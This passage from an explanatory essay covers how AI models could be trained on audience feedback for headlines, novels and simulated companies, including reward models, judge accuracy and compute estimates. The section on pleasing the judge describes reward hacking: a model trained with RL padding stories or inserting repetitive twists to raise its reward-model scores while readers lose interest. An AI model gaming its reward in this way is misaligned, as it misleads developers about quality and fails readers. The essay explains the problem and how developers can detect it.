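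| Experts' corrections and comparisons | Where a text fails and sometimes why | Little in public | Publishers, universities, AI companies | Other readers' tastes, and reasons experts can't state |
| Decisions with outcomes | Which choices worked | Unknown | Companies | Options nobody took, conversations in corridors |

### How far a little data goes

A small amount of training data matched to a particular audience or author can greatly improve a model's results. Models already trained on an enormous amount of text went from weak results to strong ones after further training on a few thousand headline tests or one author's books.

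The benefit of more data also shrank quickly. The second half of the headline tests added only two percentage points, and the models didn't imitate authors with more books any better. However, none of the 30 authors had very few books. Chakrabarty and colleagues spent between $25 and $276 per author, and at their price of $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words), even the cheapest job covered nearly a million tokens. That is probably at least a few books, so the result doesn't show that a single short story would be enough. Neither study shows how much data writing a whole novel would take, because the models wrote at most 450 words or chose between headlines.

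### Drawing out knowledge or adding it

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of fine-tuning draws out knowledge from pretraining or adds something new. The answer affects how much data the tasks need, because a few examples may be enough to draw out knowledge the model already has, but someone has to first collect any knowledge it lacks.

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost everything in pretraining and that later training only brings it to the surface. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn this into something that researchers can measure. They ask how short a program can be if it has free use of a model and must reach a given score on a task:

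C(T at score δ, given θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T using the model's weights θ

The program must contain everything added to the model, such as a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. If a short program is enough, most of what the task requires was already in the model. Nobody can compute the shortest possible length, but the length of any working program is an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a 151-kilobyte program could adapt a model to perform strongly on some tasks.

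The results from Vergara-Browne and colleagues also give the critics some support. Models fresh from pretraining often needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach their best scores, and the programs became short only after the developers' later training. Other researchers had already objected that on many tasks a model keeps improving through a great deal of fine-tuning, which it shouldn't do if the ability was there all along. The tasks Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured were maths problems, translation and following instructions, none of which depends on what an audience likes.

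Evidence from memorised text and facts shows that fine-tuning can both bring out what a model learned in pretraining and teach it new facts, though it adds new facts more slowly and less completely. Liu and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that fine-tuning on one author could bring back text by other authors that models had memorised in pretraining. Fine-tuning on machine-made text brought back much less. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes teaching a model the code for each term in a medical vocabulary. For some terms, the model already had a trace of the right code but didn't reliably give it. It learned all of these codes and had stopped improving on them by the tenth pass through the data. It learned only 60 per cent of the other codes and was still learning them at the twentieth pass.

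The final score can't show which of the two happened. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before training and that both can improve with more data. They propose measuring how much information the model absorbs on the way:

Information absorbed = total surprise at the training answers on first sight − number of answers × average surprise at a new answer after training

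Surprise is measured in bits, and a model that is guessing between two headlines has one bit of surprise at each answer. Suppose two models train on 1,000 pairs and both end with half a bit of surprise at each new pair. The first model stays at one bit for 50 pairs and then drops to half a bit, so its total is 50 × 1 + 950 × 0.5 = 525 bits. Half a bit on all 1,000 pairs would have totalled 500, so the model has absorbed the difference, 25 bits. The second model improves steadily to the end, averages 0.75 bits and totals 750, so it has absorbed 250. The first model seems to have already had the relevant knowledge and needed only a few examples to start using it.

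But even 25 bits can add new knowledge, because one bit is enough to specify whether hiding the superhero's name attracts readers or annoys them. Marking the winners in 20,000 headline pairs takes at most 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes, which is far too little to teach a model to read. Jung and An's model must therefore have learned to understand headlines during pretraining. It is unclear whether it also learned then which headlines people click.

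Researchers could decide this by training one copy of the model on the real winners and another on the same pairs with winner and loser swapped. Both copies would have to detect the same features of the headlines, and only the direction of the preference would differ. If the copy trained on the real winners learned much faster, the model must already have contained information about what readers click. If both learned equally fast, that information came from the click data. Donoway and colleagues' measure would suit the comparison, although they developed it on toy examples and warn that learning the answer format also produces a quick early gain.

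### When people watch what a platform promotes

A model trained on records of behaviour can learn something false if nobody chose at random what people saw. Suppose people finish 30 per cent of the videos that appear first when they open an app and 10 per cent of those further down, whatever the videos are about. The platform puts a celebrity's cooking video first for 90 per cent of viewers and a stranger's first for the other 10 per cent. Its log will show that people finished the celebrity's video 28 per cent of the time and the stranger's 12 per cent, though they like the two equally. A model trained on this log would learn that people prefer celebrities' videos. If the platform then used the model to decide what to promote, it would promote more celebrities, and the next log would seem to confirm the mistake.

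Such a log also reflects the creator's following and the period in which an item circulated. Jung and An's watch-time test, which used videos that the platform had inserted at random, suggests that the log may be of little use. A video's past success in the ordinary feed correctly predicted which of two inserted videos a user would watch in only 53.6 per cent of cases, although differences between viewers probably explain part of this.

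Votes on stories have a similar problem, because a story posted early has longer to collect them. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) paired stories from WritingPrompts only if the one with more votes had been posted later. They also dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs with similar totals. The longer story still won in 65 per cent of pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. This left 43,827 pairs for training. Two larger sets, with 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs, were built without some of these steps and produced worse judges.

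### Turning comparisons into a score

In mathematics the score for an attempt can be 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. No answer key exists for stories, so developers usually train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of stories. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians published in 1952. The reward model reads each story separately and gives it a number, a for story A and b for story B. The chance that a reader prefers A is then

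P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

where e is about 2.718. If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73 per cent chance. Training then compares this forecast with what the reader chose. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. It is 0.31 if the reader chose A and 1.31 if she chose B, and in the second case the training program makes a much larger correction and moves the two scores closer together. After thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score stories that nobody has read.

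The formula assumes that one number can describe a story's appeal. Suppose half of all readers love a slow ghost story and dislike a fast thriller, while the other half feel the reverse. Each story wins half the comparisons, so the reward model gives them the same score, just as it would if no reader had a preference. Paid readers of short excerpts agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance, so this may be common with fiction.

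### How often do automatic judges agree with readers?

Fein and colleagues set aside 2,480 comparisons to test judges. All dated from 2023 or later, and the stories averaged 550 words. The best LLM judge without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the story with more votes 73 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 70 per cent, and the smallest open models scored below 60. Fein and colleagues also trained reward models on the other comparisons, and these reached 78 per cent with no more than 8 billion weights. As with headlines, data about the audience helped more than a stronger model did.

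Agreement with votes on human stories didn't carry over well to stories written by models. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, used their best reward model to find the top and bottom story in each group, and showed these to 46 paid readers. The readers chose the top-ranked story 57 per cent of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41 per cent. The gap should be much larger between the first and last of 64 stories, unless the stories were all much alike or the readers had very different tastes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. Its successors may be better judges, but Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the prompted models in Jung and An's study, was still inconsistent, picking the same headline in both orders of presentation for only about 72 per cent of pairs.

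*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer, harder test in which judges pick the preferred story out of four, so guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time. GPT-4o did best among the existing judges at 66.3 per cent, and a reward model the researchers trained on about 100,000 pairs reached 75 per cent. Several existing reward models did worse than guessing, the lowest at 14.9 per cent. Xia and colleagues found that these models tend to favour AI-written stories over human-written ones.

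However, much of the "human preference" in this study came from models. Four LLMs ranked the test stories first, and people then checked the rankings or replaced them where the models disagreed strongly. Only about 6,000 of the training pairs were two human stories ranked by how many readers they had attracted. For about 30,000 more, Xia and colleagues had a model spoil a human story, for example by changing only its ending, and marked the original as the winner. The spoiled copies are a clever substitute for missing drafts, but a draft that a good novelist abandons probably fails in subtler ways. An LLM chose the winner in more than half of the pairs, so the trained judge may have learned partly to agree with other models.

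### Rubrics and reasons

Developers can also write down what they want in a rubric. For a mystery, the rubric might include whether the first scene raises a question, whether every clue appears before the solution and whether the detective's voice stays the same. An LLM judge checks each item, and the share of items the story meets becomes the reward. This works well for requirements that somebody can state, but Polanyi's paradox applies here too. The editor can't state most of what she knows about when a chapter drags, so a story could meet every item and still bore her.

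*RLMR* (2025) combines a checklist with a reward model. For each request, one model lists and checks the stated requirements, and a story that misses any of them fails the whole check. A reward model trained on 200,000 human comparisons scores the rest. The resulting writer beat both comparison methods. *Writing-Zero* (2025) has a judge set out its own principles, criticise two pieces of writing and choose one, and the choice becomes the reward for training the writer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) builds on the idea that judging is easier than producing. If a model can recognise a good story more reliably than it can write one, its own judgements can improve its writing, but probably only as far as those judgements are sound.

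Training judges to write out reasons before choosing doesn't always help. When Fein and colleagues did this with some judges, accuracy fell from 78 to 72 per cent. The editor's explanations were guesses too, so perhaps plausible reasons lead a judge away from a sound first impression. But GPT-4.1 had written the reasons these judges learned from, and those reasons may have been poor. *EnGRICH* (2026) instead trains judges on criticism written by people. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) also keeps the written reasons, on the grounds that a score alone doesn't show a writer what to improve.

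### Pleasing the judge instead of the reader

A reward model that judges most ordinary stories correctly can still train a bad writer, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores highest, even when the score is a mistake. Suppose a reward model gives a story one point for a truly moving ending and one point for every 200 extra words. Among stories that people wrote, the longer ones may often be better, so the reward model agrees with readers most of the time. But adding 1,000 words is easier than writing a moving ending and adds five points instead of one, so a model trained on these scores soon learns to pad its stories. Its scores rise while readers lose interest. One of Fein and colleagues' reward models, trained on pairs of stories they hadn't balanced for length, strongly preferred the longer story in most cases.

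Rewarding good qualities can cause the same problem. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs and noticed that the winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a surprising joke. A model rewarded for twists may put one in every story, and readers will come to expect it. A reward model that scores each story separately can't detect this repetition, just as it can't detect the repeated festival plot. And if the judge favours AI prose, as Xia and colleagues found, training will move a model further from human writing even when readers would prefer human writing.

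Developers can catch a model exploiting its judge by regularly showing the newest stories to people whose choices weren't used to train the judge. If the judge's scores keep rising while these readers' ratings don't, the model has begun to exploit the judge. The developers can then stop training the model, or retrain the judge on comparisons of the new stories. Collecting these ratings and comparisons is practical for pairs of stories like those in LitBench, which a reader can compare in less than five minutes, but much less so for whole novels.

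## How much computing power would it take to learn from slow feedback?

A model that gets one score per finished novel has to write a great many novels before it learns much from the scores. Training it this way means paying for both the readers and the computing power. If no company could afford the computing power, models could not learn to write novels or manage firms this way, however many readers and firms were available.

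Researchers use FLOP to measure the computing power that goes into training. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A token is a word or piece of a word, and an English novel of 100,000 words has about 130,000 tokens. For each token that a model reads or writes, each of its parameters (also called weights) takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so only these active parameters count. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion FLOP per token, or 2 × 10¹¹ (10¹¹ is a 1 followed by 11 zeros).

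### The effective horizon

The number of tokens a model must process to learn something depends on the task. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the computing power needed to train an AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her draft is now mainly of historical interest, but people still use its idea of an effective horizon. The effective horizon is the amount of data a model must process, on average, before anyone can tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse.

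The effective horizon for predicting the next word is very short, because the next word arrives at once. It is longer if the consequences of an action take time, if feedback is rare, or if luck affects the result. Luck can make the effective horizon much longer than the task. Suppose a change to a model raises the average sales of its novels from 2,000 copies to 2,200, and sales vary as much as in the earlier example of good and weak novels. With 1,000 novels from each version, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the averages by about 100 copies, so a gap of 200 would be barely large enough to distinguish from chance. The developers would therefore need 2,000 novels to learn that one change had helped.

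### Cotra's formula

Cotra estimated the cost of training as

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computing power the model uses per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. Epoch AI explains that a person reads three or four words in that time. H is the effective horizon in subjective seconds, so F × H is the computing power needed to get one piece of feedback. The rest of the formula, K × P^α, is the number of pieces of feedback the model needs, where P is its number of parameters. In one worked example, Cotra used 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α. With these values, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the amount of feedback needed by about 1.7.

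Her example was a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed an effective horizon of one hour, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and at least 3 billion parameters. The model would then need about 65 billion hours of play and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost $200 million in 2020. (The draft prints 10¹¹ where the number of parameters belongs, but its answer fits 3 billion.)

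Experiments give some support for multiplying by the horizon. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, varied the horizon of a toy task based on MNIST, a set of pictures of handwritten digits. A longer horizon mostly multiplied the computing power needed by a constant and hardly affected how fast it grew with the size of the model. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, used small experiments in two video games to predict the results of training runs up to 100 times larger. But they add that reinforcement learning still has no general principle for such predictions. Any figure for novels or companies is therefore a rough guess.

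### A headline, a novel and a company

The computing power needed for one attempt is easier to estimate than the number of attempts. The figures in the table are for a model with 100 billion active parameters, assuming 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

| Attempt | Tokens | Time for a person to read | FLOP for one | FLOP for 10,000 | FLOP for a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 50 | 9 seconds | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁵ |
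| Novel | 130,000 | Nearly 7 hours | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 × 10²⁸ |
| Simulated company | 20 million | 43 days without a break | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10²² | 4 × 10³⁰ |

The 50 tokens for a headline include a line about the article. The figure for the novel covers a single draft, with no planning, rereading or revision. The figure for the company comes from CEO Arena, the simulated market in which eight models compete. Yan and colleagues recorded 8.25 billion tokens for 376 companies run by models, or about 22 million each. The average per company ranged from 11 million for GPT-6 Astra to 37 million for Qwen 3.8 Max.

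The company estimate could be too high or too low. The models wrote only about 1.7 million of the 22 million tokens. The rest was input, much of it repeated, and a program can save computation by storing and reusing its earlier calculations. But the records omit some decisions, and the figure of 2 FLOP per parameter leaves out the extra work of relating each token to a long text before it.

All three estimates also assume that every attempt yields one useful piece of feedback and that judging an attempt takes no computing power. They leave out the computing power needed to update the model's weights after an attempt, which is about three times what the attempt itself takes. Including it would make the estimates about four times as high.

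Even so, running 10,000 simulated companies would take less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, or about 6 per cent with learning included. Epoch AI estimates that PaLM's training took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. AI companies rarely publish figures for their newest models, but if we assume that the largest training run today uses 10²⁷ FLOP, the same computing power could run 250 million simulated companies, not counting the learning.

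Learning from scratch might take far more than that. By Cotra's formula, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about a trillion pieces of feedback. A trillion headlines would take a hundredth of the computing power of the assumed largest run, but a trillion novels would take 26 such runs and a trillion companies would take 4,000.

### How many attempts does a pretrained model need?

Systems that learn from scratch need enormous amounts of practice. Cotra notes that DeepMind's AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of the strategy game StarCraft, while professional players of such games usually train for a few years. But developers would teach a model to read before teaching it to manage a company, so it would not be learning that job from scratch.

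The headline experiments show how much difference pretraining makes. For a model the size of Qwen3-8B, Cotra's formula gives about 140 billion pieces of feedback. Jung and An's version of Qwen became good at picking winners after about 7,600 tests, nearly 20 million times fewer. The formula counts all the training a model needs, and Qwen had already done most of it on ordinary text, so the gap doesn't show that the formula is wrong. But developers can't use the formula to estimate how much further training a pretrained model needs for a new task.

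Cotra's figures are also based on 2020 methods. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she was about right on how fast spending and the price of computing power would change, but greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve.

The number of attempts also depends on how much is left to learn. Finding the fixed rules for NovaMind and CEO Arena took only 24 and 75 trial runs, because the rules had few settings to adjust. Learning which of 200 employees need encouragement and which need a deadline would take more attempts.

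AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* argues that people still learn from far fewer examples than neural networks do, partly because evolution prepared people for long projects such as finding a mate. Developers can't fully make up for this by giving the networks more practice. Playing a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours, and nobody has made a billion different games. The argument dates from 2025, and the headline result weakens it for short tasks. No comparable experiment shows how many whole novels or companies a pretrained model would need to learn from.

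### Feedback before the end

Most of what a novelist has to learn doesn't take a whole novel to judge. A reader can spot a clumsy sentence on the page where it appears, but a clue that comes too early may spoil a scene 300 pages later. Cotra suggests that when a task mixes short and long horizons, its effective horizon may be an average of them, weighted by how much there is to learn at each length.

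Suppose that 99 per cent of a novelist's lessons show within a page of 400 tokens, and 1 per cent show only over a book of 130,000. The average length is then 0.99 × 400 + 0.01 × 130,000, or about 1,700 tokens. A trillion pieces of feedback at that length would take 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of the assumed largest run, so even learning from scratch would fit within that run before adding the compute for the learning itself. But people would still have to read ten billion novels, because 1 per cent of the trillion pieces of feedback would each depend on a whole book.

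The answer depends heavily on the mix, which nobody knows. In one of Cotra's calculations, a fixed share of the training goes to the shortest skills, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80 per cent and 4.4 years if it is 20 per cent.

Developers can also reward progress before the end. Cotra compares this to adults praising children for brushing their teeth, which has benefits years later. In CEO Arena, a new price takes effect at the next weekly decision and soon affects sales, so a model could learn pricing from the daily sales figures without waiting 500 days. Feedback on research is slower because a project typically takes between 45 and 150 days. For a novel, developers could reward each chapter, as Wan and Chen did, but this works only to the extent that the chapter scores predict whether readers will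 like the finished book.

Cotra also proposes training a model on short steps of reasoning, having it combine many of them into a careful decision, and then training it to reach the same decision directly. She argues that people make long-term decisions in much the same way and could explain the steps if asked. For example, an owner might say she sold her company because the offer was good, and the offer was good because she had no ideas for finding new customers. Tacit knowledge is difficult for this proposal, because a model trained on an editor's stated reasons would miss the parts of her judgement that she can't put into words.

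### From short tasks to long ones

A model might also get better at long tasks by practising short ones. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argues that success at long tasks depends mostly on making plans, dividing up the work, and noticing and correcting mistakes. People use these skills repeatedly within a project, so a model that learned them on week-long tasks could apply them to year-long ones. AI Futures Project points out that length alone isn't a problem for people, since teenagers publish fan fiction longer than any Shakespeare play.

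OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 shows that partial transfer can be enough. A match lasts about 20 minutes, but according to Cotra the system beat strong human players after training with a horizon of about two minutes. It was so good at close combat that its mediocre strategy for the whole match didn't matter much. Similarly, a novel with excellent pages might succeed despite a weak plot. But good weekly decisions about stock don't help a company whose whole product line is a mistake.

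The best-known measurements of progress on long tasks come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and works out the length of task that a model completes half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. The time horizon measures what a trained model can do, whereas Cotra's effective horizon measures how much work goes into one piece of feedback during training.

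*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gave time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It found that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

The recent time horizons are uncertain. A correction in March 2026 lowered some of them by up to 20 per cent, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. These horizons also allow the model to fail half the time, which would be too often for a manager running long projects. In the 2025 measurements that AI Futures Project describes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do 15-minute tasks with 80 per cent reliability and tasks of about an hour with 50 per cent reliability.

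METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), also checked tasks for 16 "messiness" features that make real work harder than a test, such as limited resources or surroundings that change while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both, which is some evidence that progress isn't confined to tidy tasks. However, no task had more than half of the 16 features, and even a messy programming task has a result that someone can test.

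The trend may also not carry over to judgement tasks because it may depend on training that is harder to do for them. METR's researchers suggest that growth has been faster since 2024 because developers began training models with reinforcement learning on the outcomes of whole tasks. This training suits software because a program can score the attempts, whereas people have to read a novel to judge it. Skills such as planning and keeping notes may well transfer from software, and a model that kept better notes might have remembered Luna's handbook. But practice at programming would teach it much less about how an employee responds to being forgiven 17 times.

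*Elastic Horizon* (2026) proposes using practice on short tasks to prepare agents for long ones, in which they get a single reward, based on success or failure, after many steps. It adjusts the number of steps allowed to the agent's current competence instead of always allowing the maximum. For example, a model might manage a market stall for a day before it manages a shop for a month, though it would still need to practise on some shops in the final stage.

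### Readers, firms and years

Computing power is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for a pretrained model that needs thousands of attempts. The next table shows what 10,000 attempts would cost at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a rate Cotra considered optimistic for 2020. It leaves out the cost of learning, which would make the totals about four times as large.

| 10,000 attempts | Computing power | Feedback |
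|---|---|---|
| Headlines | $1 | About two months of tests at Upworthy's rate |
| Novels | $2,600 | 67,000 hours of reading, with one reader per novel |
| Simulated companies | $400,000 | Supplied by the simulator |
| Real companies | $400,000 | 500 days of trading and $5 billion in starting cash |

In the last row, each real company starts with $500,000, the same as a company in CEO Arena. Some of the money would come back, and a smaller business could start with less, but computing power would still be a tiny part of the total cost.

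Simulated companies avoid nearly all of this expense, but a model can learn from them only what the programmers put into the equations. Simulating another million companies this way is far easier than simulating one employee realistically. Yan and colleagues say nobody has tested whether results from their simulated market transfer to real firms.

Developers can't avoid the wait by spending more money either, because a model needs the results of one round before it can improve for the next. Suppose they update a model 20 times, with 500 companies in each round. In CEO Arena, a model has at most an hour for each of 72 decisions, so a round takes about three days and the training about two months. Training on real companies that trade for 500 days would take 27 years. Training on novels judged by their first 90 days of sales would take about five years, plus the time to publish them.

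Cotra saw this problem in her own plan for long-horizon training. She wrote that the model would have to run much faster than real time and could deal with people for only a tiny part of its practice. That may work for proving theorems, but a manager most needs to practise dealing with people.

Some judgement tasks need little computing power but have slow feedback. A model can read a manuscript and recommend an offer within minutes, but the sales figures arrive a year or more later. A publisher that releases 100 books a year would need a century to produce 10,000 results. Old records are the quickest way to get more results. A publisher that opened fifty years of its files could give a model 5,000 at once, though many would reflect tastes that have since changed.
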